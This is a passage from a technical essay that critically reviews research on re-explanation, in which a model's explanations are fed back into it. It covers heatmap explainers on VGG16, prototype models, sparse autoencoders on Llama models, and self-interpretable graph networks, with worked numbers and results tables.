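Suppose that B's 3 points count only when D is also present. The full input still totals 10, but zeroing D now removes its own 1 point and B's 3. The scores are 4, 3, 2 and 4, so the explainer keeps A and D, which are above the mean of 3.25. Their total is 5, just enough for the class. On the second pass B is gone, so D scores only 1. That is below the mean of 1.25 over all four positions, so D drops out, and A's 4 points alone are not enough for the class.

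This version of the rule could never change its selection after round 1 in the plain sum, so the change in round 2 shows that D's high score in this model depended on B, which the first explanation had left out. A user who saw only "A and D" would not have known that, which is a good reason to run the explainer a second time.

The number of rounds can also affect whether an explanation gets a certificate. La Malfa and colleagues suggest adjusting how much the explainer removes at a time to see more of the intermediate steps. But a certificate requires the property to hold at every step, so adding steps adds chances to fail. Suppose that three features contribute 6, −3 and 2, for a total of 5, and the class again needs at least 5. An explainer that keeps only the largest feature in the first round gets a total of 6 and a certificate. One that removes the 2 first gets 6 − 3 = 3 and loses the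 class, then regains it in the next round by removing the −3. Both end at the same fixed point, but only the first gets a certificate. The paper shows a SHAP explanation of an item of clothing that loses and regains its class in this way.

The paper defines a feature-based explainer as one that returns a subset of the features, but it does not give the rule that turned scores from LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to the pixels) into subsets. The rule probably did not simply keep the k highest-scoring features, because the explanations took several rounds to stop changing. The code is public, but the paper should still state the rule alongside the results, because a different rule could have reversed some of them.

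### Prototypes can go round in circles

A prototype-based model stores its prototypes (the set S) as lists of numbers. An encoder, e, turns an image into such a list, and a decoder, d, turns a list back into an image. Re-explanation finds the prototype nearest to the input, decodes it into an image, and then finds the prototype nearest to that image.

If encoding perfectly undid decoding, the answer would always be the same prototype. In practice some detail is lost on the way, and the re-encoded image may land closer to another one. In symbols, a prototype p is self-consistent if, of all the prototypes p′ in S,

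the distance δ(e(d(p)), p′) is smallest when p′ = p

Only prototypes that meet this condition can be fixed points. If one prototype leads to a second, the second to a third, and the third back to the second, the explanation alternates between the second and third forever.

La Malfa and colleagues prove that the process always ends in either a fixed point or a cycle. There are finitely many prototypes, so one must eventually repeat, and because the process is deterministic, everything that followed it the first time will follow it again. The theorem also holds if no prototype is allowed to point to itself, in which case every sequence ends in a cycle of two or more prototypes.

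As with deletion, this holds whether or not the explanations are good. Every path would still end in a fixed point or a cycle if each prototype pointed to one chosen at random. The share of prototypes that are self-consistent can be informative. With random pointing, it would average 1 in 10 for a set of ten prototypes and 1 in 100 for a set of a hundred, so a model with a far higher share did not get it by luck.

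A cycle may be harmless if all its prototypes belong to the same class. For a handwritten 7, alternating between two styles of 7 still supports the prediction. The paper shows that a sequence is guaranteed to stay within a class if each prototype in that class, once decoded and re-encoded, is at least as close to some prototype of its own class as to any prototype of another. However, this guarantee starts at the first prototype, not at the original image. These models classify an image by its distances to all the prototypes, so the nearest one may belong to a different class from the prediction. The sequence could then stay within that other class from the first step.

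### Sparse autoencoders can fade to nothing

An SAE needs no support function, because it already turns its features back into activations. Researchers can feed this reconstruction straight back into the SAE. The certificate here concerns the language model's next-word probabilities, which should stay about the same when researchers replace the original activations with each successive reconstruction.

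Activations are continuous numbers with infinitely many possible values, so the process may never settle. La Malfa and colleagues first analyse a simplified, linear SAE, in which every pass multiplies the activations by the same matrix W. The result depends on the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which it scales certain directions. Activations along a direction with a factor of 1 stay the same, those with a factor between 0 and 1 shrink towards zero, and those with a factor above 1 grow without limit. A complex eigenvalue of size 1 makes the activations rotate indefinitely.

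Two of these outcomes resemble the trivial cases for feature attributions. As the paper notes, an SAE that reconstructs everything perfectly is immediately at a fixed point, like an explainer that returns the whole input. If every factor is below 1, all inputs converge to zero, and the fixed point contains no information about any of them. Since SAEs normally run once, a user might never notice that an SAE preserves only 90% of every direction, but repeating it would leave 35% after 10 passes and about 0.5% after 50.

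If exactly one factor is 1 and the rest are smaller, every input ends up on the same line, at a position that depends on the input. La Malfa and colleagues say that all inputs reach the same point, which isn't quite right.

Real SAEs keep only the most active features, and the set they keep may change from one pass to the next. Proving convergence would mean checking every possible combination of active features, which is infeasible for an SAE with thousands of features. The alternative is to prove a limit on how much the SAE can magnify the difference between any two inputs, but according to the paper, such limits are hard to estimate or too loose to be useful.

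Explanations in words are harder still, and the paper leaves them for future work. It argues against assuming monotonicity for them, because people and language models jump to conclusions from incomplete evidence and take them back when they learn more. A second explanation may therefore be longer than the first, so the deletion argument gives no reason to expect that the explanations will stop changing.

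### Lipton's why regress

La Malfa and colleagues also give a much stronger version of the "why regress" than the one mentioned earlier, in which questioning a good explanation again teaches us something more. In the stronger version, an explanation should itself be explainable by the same mechanism. This requirement conflicts with Peter Lipton's philosophical account of the regress in his 2001 chapter *What Good Is an Explanation?*

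The regress arises because almost any answer to a "why" question invites another "why". Lipton's example is the moon, which always shows the earth the same side because it takes as long to spin once as to complete an orbit. One can then ask why the two periods are equal, but a person who can't answer that still understands why we see only one side.

Lipton calls the regress benign because an explanation can give understanding even if nobody has explained the explanation. He rejects any theory of understanding that requires otherwise, including the view that explaining something means relating it to what is familiar. If only the familiar can explain, and whatever is familiar is already understood, then facts we don't understand could never explain anything. He prefers the view that explanations give causes, partly because we can know that one event caused another without knowing what caused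 the first. The paper's stronger principle fails his test. La Malfa and colleagues also use the word "benign", but they mean that each further round of explanation teaches us something.

Another difference matters more for the method. The second question about the moon concerns a new fact, that the two periods are equal. If the bank explains a refusal by missed payments and debts, the corresponding question is why the model counts missed payments so heavily, and the answer might be the data the bank trained it on. In re-explanation, we instead ask why the model would refuse another applicant with the same income, debts and missed payments but no time at the address. This is the original question again, about a different input, perhaps a very odd one unlike anything in the training data.

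The two inputs can have different answers, as the four-feature model shows. Lipton suggests that causes explain because they make the difference between something happening and not happening. In his example, a fox kills a rabbit in a place full of foxes. That fox's movements explain the death poorly, because another fox would probably have caught the rabbit anyway. Similarly, no single feature makes the difference to the class in the plain sum of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Even without A, the largest, the total is 6, which is enough. But once C and D are gone, A and B total 7 and removing either one loses the class, so each now makes the difference, although neither did in the input that the user wanted explained.

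So a change on the second pass doesn't by itself show that the first explanation was wrong. In the example with the interaction, D's score of 4 in the full input was correct, and so was its score of 1 after B was removed.

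## What repeated explanation showed in image classifiers and language models

La Malfa and colleagues tested repeated explanation with heatmaps, prototypes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With heatmaps, the result depended heavily on how much of the image the explainer kept. With SAEs, every run converged, but the language model often stopped giving correct answers during the run.

### Heatmaps for an image classifier

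The classifier was VGG16, a standard image network with 16 layers of learned weights. The researchers trained it separately on three datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). After only five passes through the data, its accuracy was 94% on MNIST, 85% on FashionMNIST and 88% on CIFAR10. The MNIST result is poor, since most of the prototype models in the same paper got about 99%.

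The researchers explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In LRP, each layer divides the score it receives among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The researchers set discarded pixels to zero, and an explanation passed if the predicted class stayed the same in every round.

In the October 2025 revision of the paper, the predicted class stayed the same under repeated explanation for 15% of MNIST inputs with LIME, 30% with SHAP and 97% with LRP. But LRP's final explanations kept about 1,014 of the 1,024 pixels, so LRP behaved much like a trivial explainer that returns the whole image. Removing ten pixels from a digit almost never changes the network's prediction, whichever ten are removed.

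An earlier version of the paper gave LRP 0% on the same dataset. These are its full results:

| Dataset | Explainer | Features left at the end | Class survived | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIME | 81 of 1,024 | 4% | 3.6 |
| MNIST | SHAP | 133 of 1,024 | 30% | 9.7 |
| MNIST | LRP | 0 of 1,024 | 0% | 15.2 |
| FashionMNIST | LIME | 41 of 1,024 | 1% | 3.2 |
| FashionMNIST | SHAP | 72 of 1,024 | 22% | 14.9 |
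| FashionMNIST | LRP | 37 of 1,024 | 10% | 15.9 |
| CIFAR10 | LIME | 45,158 of 150,528 | 5% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR10 | SHAP | 19,065 of 150,528 | 52% | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10 | LRP | 47,867 of 150,528 | 12% | 38.4 |

The two versions of the paper give opposite results on whether LRP passes this test on MNIST. LRP went from deleting every pixel to deleting almost none, and its score went from the worst possible to nearly perfect. On CIFAR10 it went from 12% in 38 rounds to 26% in about five. LRP is the same method in both versions, so the difference presumably comes from the choices around it, such as the rule for selecting pixels from their scores.

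The averages for LIME are misleading too. On MNIST its explanations kept an average of 81 pixels out of 1,024, with a standard deviation of 266. With that average, the standard deviation can't exceed √(81 × 943) ≈ 276, which it reaches only if every explanation keeps either all the pixels or none. LIME's explanations must therefore have been nearly all-or-nothing, and hardly any can have picked out about 81 important pixels. The same is true on FashionMNIST, where the standard deviation was 195 and the limit is 201.

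La Malfa and colleagues say LIME scored low because it is a local explainer, whereas SHAP and LRP "act globally". This isn't convincing, because SHAP and LRP also explained one prediction at a time. And in the earlier version, LRP did worse than LIME on MNIST.

With ten classes of equal size, a network that gave the same class to every image with deleted pixels would keep the original class about 10% of the time. LRP's scores of 10% on FashionMNIST and 12% on CIFAR10 are hardly better, and LIME's are worse. Deleting the same number of pixels at random would be an even more informative comparison, but the experiment compares the three explainers only with each other.

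SHAP on CIFAR10 is the most promising result. It kept the class for 52% of images, with 13% of the input left at the end. LRP kept the class less often even with 32% left, so SHAP's score can't come simply from leaving more of the image in place.

SHAP took exactly 10.0 rounds on CIFAR10, with a standard deviation of zero, and it would be odd for every photograph to need the same number. A limit of ten rounds would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention one. Any such limit would have to be specific to SHAP on CIFAR10, since SHAP took 14.9 rounds on FashionMNIST and LRP took 38.4 on CIFAR10. If there was a limit, these explanations may not have converged. The 52% would then be an upper bound, because further rounds could only reduce the number of surviving images.

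### Black pixels and missing dogs

Zeroing most of a photograph may change the predicted class because of the black areas rather than the loss of what they covered. La Malfa and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with LRP, comparing zeroing with three gentler support functions. The class stayed the same for 26% of images with zeroing, 26% with discarded pixels faded by 30% per round, 24% with blurring, and 14% with the gaps filled from the average image of a class.

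They conclude that the results are robust to the choice of support function. That is fair for fading and blurring, but 14% is only about half of 26%. Similar percentages also don't show that the same images survived, or that the explainer selected the same pixels in them.

The number of rounds was not robust. Fading took 69 rounds on average, while the other three took between five and seven. Fading leaves a discarded pixel with 70% of its value each round, so the pixel never quite reaches zero, and after 69 rounds about two parts in a hundred billion remain. The higher count mostly reflects how many rounds pass before a computer treats the change as zero.

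No photograph of a dog in the CIFAR10 test set kept its class through re-explanation, whether the researchers used LIME, SHAP or LRP. In the later rounds, the network classified the dog images as cats 57% of the time, horses 27% and birds 14%. It was already weak on dogs, getting 59.5% of them right compared with 88–90% for most classes, but that still means roughly 600 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set started out with the correct class.

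La Malfa and colleagues argue that re-explanation reveals which features the network associates with other classes, which accuracy doesn't. This is possible, but counting the wrong classes that the network gives to complete photographs of dogs would take less computation and would show whether it already confuses them with cats. Deleting random pixels would show whether the explainers contributed to the change from dog to cat. If the network also classifies dogs as cats after random deletion, the result is about how this network handles damaged images.

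### Prototypes after decoding and re-encoding

The second experiment used two prototype-based models, ProtoVAE and PrototypeDNN. A prototype of a 7 would fail the self-consistency test if, for example, its decoded picture lost the crossbar and was therefore closest to a 7 without one.

The researchers trained both models on MNIST and FashionMNIST with 10, 20, 50 and 100 prototypes. The share of self-consistent prototypes mostly fell as the number grew:

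| Prototypes | ProtoVAE, MNIST | ProtoVAE, FashionMNIST | PrototypeDNN, MNIST | PrototypeDNN, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 60% | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 32% | 22% | 84% | 70% |
| 100 | 18% | 8% | 75% | 67% |

Even 8% self-consistency among a hundred prototypes is well above the 1% expected by chance. ProtoVAE had 10, 12, 16 and 18 self-consistent prototypes on MNIST as the total rose from 10 to 100, and 10, 7, 11 and 8 on FashionMNIST. Few of the additional prototypes were self-consistent, perhaps because many were near-duplicates that the decoder couldn't tell apart. PrototypeDNN's count rose from 10 to 75 on MNIST, so most of its additional prototypes remained distinct.

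The trade-off the paper describes between self-consistency and accuracy applies mainly to ProtoVAE, and mostly to the increase from 10 prototypes to 20. On FashionMNIST, that increase raised ProtoVAE's accuracy from 66% to 91% and cut its self-consistency from 100% to 35%. Going from 20 prototypes to 100 added less than one percentage point of accuracy. PrototypeDNN was about as accurate with 10 prototypes as with 100.

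Most of the failures were harmless. Re-explanation that started from a prototype stayed within the same class for 86–100% of prototypes, depending on the configuration, so a 7 usually led to another 7. When the researchers prevented prototypes from pointing to themselves, ProtoVAE's same-class rate with ten prototypes on MNIST fell from 100% to 0%, probably because each of the ten digits had only one prototype.

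The more serious failures happened when re-explanation started from a test image. PrototypeDNN with ten prototypes on MNIST had perfect self-consistency, so every sequence stopped at the first prototype it reached. Yet the class changed for about a fifth of the images that the model classified correctly. Because each sequence had only one step, the nearest prototype to each of these images must have belonged to a different class from the prediction.

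In one of the paper's examples, ProtoVAE classified an ambiguous digit as a 5 although the three nearest prototypes looked like another digit. The model can do this because it uses the distances to all the prototypes. But a user who sees only the nearest one gets an explanation that contradicts the prediction, and self-consistency among the prototypes cannot fix that. Comparing the class of the nearest prototype with the predicted class would detect the problem without re-explanation.

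### Feeding a sparse autoencoder its own output

For the third experiment, GPT-4 wrote about 100 questions of each type: numerical ("the square root of 16="), multiple choice, and general knowledge. Each answer was one token, the unit of text that a language model predicts, which may be a word or part of one. The researchers ran the activations at the question's last token through an SAE, put the reconstruction back into the language model, and checked whether the model's next token was the right answer. For the repeated version, they kept running the reconstruction through the SAE until it stopped changing.

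On Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion learned weights, every run converged. Accuracy fell from 64% to 0% on numerical questions, but only from 97% to 93% on multiple-choice questions. The paper's text attributes the 93% to numerical questions, but its table lists it under multiple choice.

The appendix repeats the experiment on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These are the numerical questions:

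| Passes through the SAE | Correct | Right answer among top five tokens | Feature overlap with first pass | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 98% | – | – |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | – | 0.15 |
| 2 | 61% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Until convergence (29 on average) | 0% | 0% | 0.02 | 10.1 |

The feature overlap is the Jaccard measure described earlier, applied to the sets of active features. If the SAE used 32 features at a time, an overlap of 0.87 would mean that about 30 of them matched the first pass, and an overlap of 0.02 would mean that about one did.

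The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one,

KL = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the original model is certain that the next token is "4". The formula then reduces to −ln Q(4). A divergence of 0.15 means that the model still gives "4" a probability of 86%, while 10.1 means about 1 in 24,000. Picking at random from Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens would give 11.8, so by the time the SAE converged, very little of the original prediction was left.

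The single pass is the one that matters for most users, and it did fairly well. It wasn't perfect, but SAEs normally leave part of the activations unexplained, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) calls "dark matter". A reconstruction should reproduce what the model was doing, mistakes included, so the rise in correct answers from 54% to 62% doesn't count in the SAE's favour. With about 100 questions, though, a net gain of eight answers could be partly luck.

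The smaller model collapsed completely on the multiple-choice questions. It got 73% right on its own, 76% after one pass and 0% after convergence, with an overlap of 0.03. Guessing at random among the four letters would get about 25% right. The model's score of zero, without the right letter even among the top five tokens, suggests that it was no longer choosing between the letters.

The larger model preserved almost all of its answers to the same type of question. The difference may come from the SAEs rather than model size, because an SAE fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so the two experiments used different ones. A multiple-choice answer may also be easier to preserve, since the activations only have to encode one letter out of four, but that wouldn't explain why the smaller model failed to preserve it.

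### What the collapse says about the SAE

La Malfa and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they conclude that these results raise serious doubts about the features that SAEs extract. Small errors compound over repeated passes. If each of 29 passes replaced two of 32 features at random, only about five of the originals would remain, even though each pass was 94% accurate.

Convergence itself also tells us little. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) studies autoencoders applied repeatedly to their own output. If the autoencoder brings neighbouring inputs closer together and has learned the distribution of its training data well enough, repetition moves an input towards whatever is common in that data. Training often encourages this contraction, and the process can then settle at points called attractors. The activations for "What is 7 squared?" could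 end up at the same attractor as those for many other questions, and no longer contain any information about 7 or squares.

Comparing the final activations for different questions would easily show whether this happened to Llama. The published overlaps compare each question only with its own first pass. If the activations for all the questions ended in a few places, the fixed points describe the SAE and its training data rather than explain individual answers.

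The second pass is better evidence than the twenty-ninth because errors have not had much chance to accumulate. The first reconstruction consists entirely of features that the SAE selected, so an encoder that could reliably recover features from a mixture of them should select the same ones again. Instead, the overlap was between 0.87 and 0.88 across the three types of question, which is a modest but real inconsistency.

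One likely cause is the way SAEs select features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares them with sparse coding, an older technique. Sparse coding finds the best few features for each input by solving a new optimization problem, while an SAE learns to compute them in one pass, which is faster but somewhat less precise. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual SAE encoder is too simple. Apart from the step that discards all but the strongest features, it only multiplies and adds, and earlier work found such encoders inadequate even when the list of possible features was fixed in advance.

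The remedy in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also involves repetition, but of a different kind. The encoder makes a first selection, then revises it four times:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopKₖ(S z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

z is the list of feature strengths, which all start at zero, and AbsTopKₖ keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. The matrices S and W and the offset b are learned. Every step uses the original activations x, so a later step can correct an earlier mistake. Re-explanation replaces x with the latest reconstruction, so a pass cannot recover what an earlier one lost.

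Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three experiments, and later work on re-explanation studies a different kind of model. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) applies re-explanation to graph networks and measures how much the explanation itself changes, which can't be determined by checking whether the predicted class stays the same.

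Even an SAE that passed perfectly could have found the wrong features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the case where all the activations lie along a single line. If the line points straight up, one SAE could have two features that point left and right, each tilted up by 10 degrees. Adding equal amounts of both cancels the sideways parts and leaves only the upward part, so the reconstruction is exact. A second SAE could do the same with features that point forwards and backwards, also tilted up.

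The cosine similarity between a feature of the first SAE and one of the second is sin²(10°) ≈ 0.03, so the features are almost unrelated, and a smaller tilt brings the similarity as close to zero as we like. Both SAEs return every activation unchanged, so every activation is a fixed point and the language model's answers stay the same. But neither SAE has a feature that points up, the only direction in which the activations vary.

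## Graph networks that give a different explanation the second time

Re-explanation is a fairer test for self-interpretable graph networks than for image classifiers, because these networks learn to predict from partly masked inputs. A group at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China has used them to study how the explanation changes from one pass to the next.

### How the network scores, masks and predicts

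A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and the task might be to predict whether the molecule causes mutations. A typical self-interpretable graph network does this in four steps:

1. An encoder describes each atom by a list of numbers, then updates the list by mixing in the lists of the atoms bonded to it (message passing). After two rounds, an atom's list also reflects atoms two bonds away.
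2. For each bond, an explainer takes the lists of its two atoms and computes a score between 0 and 1.
3. The network multiplies the messages along each bond by that bond's score, so a bond that scores 0.1 carries a tenth of its former message.
4. The encoder runs again on this masked graph, and a classifier predicts from the result.

The scores form the mask M, which is the explanation. The masked graph is Gₛ = G ⊙ M, where ⊙ means multiplying each edge of the graph G by its score.

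Researchers generally trust these explanations more than those of an outside explainer such as LIME, because the classifier receives only the masked graph. But *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reported limitations in several of these networks and in the metrics for judging them.

Training usually balances two aims, a correct prediction and a short explanation. One design, SMGNN, minimizes

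classification error + β × (sum of the scores ÷ number of edges)

where a larger β puts more pressure on the network to give edges low scores. Another design, GAT, has no such pressure and learns only to predict correctly. GSAT pulls the scores towards a preset distribution. CAL trains the network so that the left-out part of the graph contains no information about the class, but it uses the full graph for its final prediction, so its mask is not a bottleneck in the same way.

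### Different seeds, different bonds

The group's first paper, *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), examines why networks trained with different random seeds give different explanations. It identifies redundancy as the root cause. Training limits the size of explanations too weakly, so the mask includes edges that the prediction doesn't need. One training run might give an irrelevant carbon–carbon bond a score of 0.8 and another might give it 0.1. If both networks classify the molecule correctly, nothing in training favours either score.

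Tai and colleagues found redundancy difficult to eliminate, although a larger β would seem to solve the problem. Part of the difficulty is that researchers often choose β by accuracy on held-out data. Extra edges rarely harm accuracy, so this procedure tends to select a weak penalty. The group instead proposes an ensemble, which combines the explanations of several separately trained networks so that edges on which they disagree count for less.

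An average over different models may describe none of them, as the gene-activity experiments showed. This is less of a risk if the networks' explanations differ only in edges that neither network needs, but comparing seeds can't establish which edges each network needs.

### Feeding the masked graph back in

Re-explanation removes that uncertainty by using a single trained network. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fed each network's masked graph back into it and compared the second mask with the first. If three edges score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on the first pass and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on the second, the average difference is 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17. A self-consistent explanation has a difference of zero, so it is a fixed point of re-explanation.

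The experiments used one dataset of artificial graphs (BA-2MOTIFS) and three of molecules (3MR, BENZENE and MUTAGENICITY), in which people had already marked the edges that matter. The masks often changed considerably the second time, but mostly on edges marked as unimportant, while the important ones stayed nearly the same.

Tai and colleagues then trained the networks to be self-consistent. They froze the encoder of an ordinary trained network and kept training the explainer and classifier with an additional loss, |Gₛ⁽¹⁾ − Gₛ⁽²⁾|, the difference between the first and second explanations. In their case study, five separately trained SMGNNs gave visibly different explanations before this step and similar ones after it. The added loss compared each network's explanations only with its own, so the closer agreement between explanations from different networks is a good sign.

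However, self-consistency training has a trivial solution. If every edge scores 1, the network returns the whole input and the additional loss is zero. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, the group's third paper, GAT came very close to this on MUTAGENICITY, where its average edge score rose from 89% to 99.99% after the training.

Its agreement with the human annotations fell at the same time, from 91.7% to 81.8%. These figures are AUCs, the chance that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing would get 50%. The network's accuracy rose slightly, and its predictions never changed when it received only its own explanation. Someone who looked only at consistency and accuracy would have judged this training a success.

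Adding a size penalty prevented the collapse. GAT's average score then fell to 10% and its AUC rose to 98.3%. SMGNN has identical figures, presumably because it is GAT with a size penalty.

### Why only some edges change

The third paper, from May 2026, examines why the explanation changes. On the first pass, every bond carries its full message. On the second, each bond carries only a fraction of its message, set by its first score. This changes the atoms' lists of numbers, which the explainer uses to compute the scores. The network's weights are the same on both passes and nothing is random at prediction time, so the altered messages must be the cause.

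This doesn't explain why the important edges' scores barely change. The paper's hypothesis is that the network has learned to recognize some edges from the features of the atoms they connect, and gives those edges a stable high or low score. The remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores depend mostly on what surrounds them.

Suppose two bonds each touch four others. The first is important, and its score is 0.52 from its own atoms plus 0.02 times the total weight of its neighbours. The second has no signal of its own, and its score is 0.2 times the total weight of its neighbours. On the first pass every neighbour has a weight of 1, so the first bond scores 0.52 + 0.08 = 0.60 and the second scores 0.80, ranking higher although it matters less. On the second pass, each neighbour's weight is its score from the first. If those scores add up to 1.5, the important bond scores 0.52 + 0.03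 = 0.55, a change of only 0.05, while the other falls to 0.30, a change of 0.5.

The paper also explains how β could affect which edges have a signal. Moderate pressure allows high scores on the important edges while pushing many of the others down. Extreme pressure leaves too little total score even for the important edges, so some of them lose their signal too.

A proposition is meant to make this precise. If K is the total score that the penalty allows, the scores stay within it with probability at least q whenever

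K ≥ |Eₚ|μₚ + |Eₙ|μₙ + |E_c|(μ_c + ½√(q/(1 − q)))

Here |Eₚ|, |Eₙ| and |E_c| are the numbers of edges with a high signal, a low signal and no signal, and each μ is the average score in that group. The condition is correct but often useless. For q = 0.8, the last term inside the brackets is ½√4 = 1, so the formula leaves room for a score of more than 1 on each edge without a signal. No edge can score more than 1, so that much room would always be enough. The proposition adds little to the argument about limited room, which makes sense without it.

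The experimental support comes from SMGNN on the artificial graphs. For each edge, the researchers compared how much its score changed between passes with the average change in its neighbours' scores. With a small β, the two were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones. The correlation for important edges rose with β, increased sharply at β = 0.5, and at β = 1 could exceed the correlation for unimportant edges. Accuracy was around 95–97% at smaller β, about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

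The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. An edge's surroundings change by the amount its neighbours' messages shrink, which is 1 minus each neighbour's first score. The researchers instead measured how far the neighbours' scores moved, which is also a result of the masking. Neighbouring edges also share a node, whose list of numbers goes into both of their scores, so their scores would tend to move together under many hypotheses.

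The hypothesis can also explain either result. The correlation for unimportant edges was only moderate, and the paper takes this as a sign that some of them have a stable low signal, but a strong correlation would have counted as evidence that they depend on their surroundings. A better test would be to weaken an edge's neighbours by random amounts, leave its own nodes alone, and see whether the same edges moved. The researchers describe their account as a perspective supported by observation, not a rigorous causal proof.

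### Using the change as a correction

If unstable scores are mostly noise, one can reduce them without retraining anything. The method in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, which the paper calls self-denoising, runs the network twice and replaces each edge's first score m with

max(0, (1 − η × Δs) × m)

where Δs is the distance that the score moved and η is the strength of the correction. For the two bonds above, with η = 1:

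- The important bond goes from 0.6 to (1 − 0.05) × 0.6 = 0.57.
- The unimportant bond goes from 0.8 to (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40.

The important bond now ranks first. The correction has to be strong enough for this, and the paper gives the threshold. Writing m⁺ for the important edge's score and m⁻ for the unimportant edge's, the order changes when

η > (m⁻ − m⁺) / (m⁻Δs⁻ − m⁺Δs⁺) = 0.2 / (0.40 − 0.03) ≈ 0.54

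At η = 0.5 the scores would be 0.585 and 0.60, still in the wrong order.

The result assumes that the unimportant edge is less stable than the important one. If it isn't, the correction can introduce a mistake. For example, if an important edge scores 0.8 and moves by 0.3, while an unimportant one scores 0.7 and moves by 0.02, their corrected scores are 0.56 and 0.686, so the unimportant edge ranks higher. The formula also lowers a score by the same amount whether it rose or fell on the second pass, so an edge that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 ends up at 0.3.

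In the main experiments, self-denoising improved the AUC in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points and the average was about 1.2. Many of the networks already scored 97% or more, so they had little room to improve. The results were mostly similar with two other types of encoder, but GSAT's AUC on the artificial graphs fell by a few hundredths of a point.

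Here are the AUCs for two of the molecule datasets, with self-consistency training (without any added size penalty) for comparison:

| Dataset | Design | Original | Self-denoising | Self-consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENZENE | GAT | 83.5% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| BENZENE | CAL | 77.6% | 79.1% | 88.7% |
| BENZENE | SMGNN | 84.4% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| BENZENE | GSAT | 90.7% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
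| MUTAGENICITY | GAT | 91.7% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| MUTAGENICITY | CAL | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| MUTAGENICITY | SMGNN | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| MUTAGENICITY | GSAT | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Training can achieve more than self-denoising, as it does with CAL on BENZENE, but it can also fail badly. With the size penalty added where GAT and CAL needed it, training beat self-denoising in 10 of the 16 combinations.

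Self-denoising adds 4–6% to the computing time, while an ensemble of five networks adds about 400%. These figures presumably include training, since a second pass would add much more than 6% to the time for a single prediction. Applying self-denoising before combining the networks gave better results than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors.

However, AUC measures plausibility, or agreement with human annotators. According to the paper, earlier work checked that the annotations in these datasets match what such networks rely on, which makes the improvement more meaningful. Results were mixed on a measure closer to faithfulness, the share of predictions that change when the network receives only the explanation. For GAT on MUTAGENICITY, this share rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. The researchers correctly note that this measure favours explanations that keep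 nearly everything, but discounting it leaves agreement with the annotations as the main evidence for self-denoising.

The correction also removes part of the reason to trust the explanation, because the user sees corrected scores while the network made its prediction from the original mask. Predicting again from the corrected graph fixes this, but may change the prediction. In practice, accuracy changed little. Training the classifier on corrected graphs for ten more rounds raised accuracy by up to 8 points, though the results table doesn't include a network given the extra training without the correction.

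### Does a faithful explanation have to be self-consistent?

The case for self-consistency training rests on a claimed link with faithfulness. On the web page for their paper, Tai and colleagues write the link as an implication:

f(Gₛ) = f(G) ⟹ h(Gₛ) = h(G)

Here f is the whole network and h is the part that turns a graph into its masked version. In words, if the explanation alone leads to the same prediction, then explaining it again gives the same explanation.

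A graph network can make the same prediction twice and give a different explanation each time. Suppose the prediction depends only on a nitrogen–oxygen bond. The first mask gives that bond 0.9 and a carbon–carbon bond 0.8, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The prediction is identical because the carbon–carbon bond has no effect on it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes the general point that several different parts of a graph can each reproduce the same prediction, so the prediction can't determine the explanation.

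In the group's own results on artificial graphs, GSAT always predicted the same class when given only its explanation, but some of its explanation scores must still have changed between passes. Self-denoising changes only unstable scores, and it raised GSAT's AUC from 99.30% to 99.44%.

Training relies on the reverse implication, that self-consistency implies faithfulness. This holds almost by construction. Let c be the part of the network that predicts from the masked graph, so that f(G) = c(h(G)) and f(Gₛ) = c(h(Gₛ)). If h(Gₛ) = h(G), both predictions come from the same masked graph, so they are equal. This requires the second mask to replace the first, as it does in the group's definition. If the network applied both masks, an edge with a score of 0.6 would carry only 0.36 of its message on the second pass. The argument also fails for CAL, which predicts from the full graph.

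Self-consistency training pushes a network towards faithfulness only in the narrow sense that the prediction stays the same. GAT's nearly complete mask met this definition perfectly. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that existing measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, since an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

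### Explanations that only encode the answer

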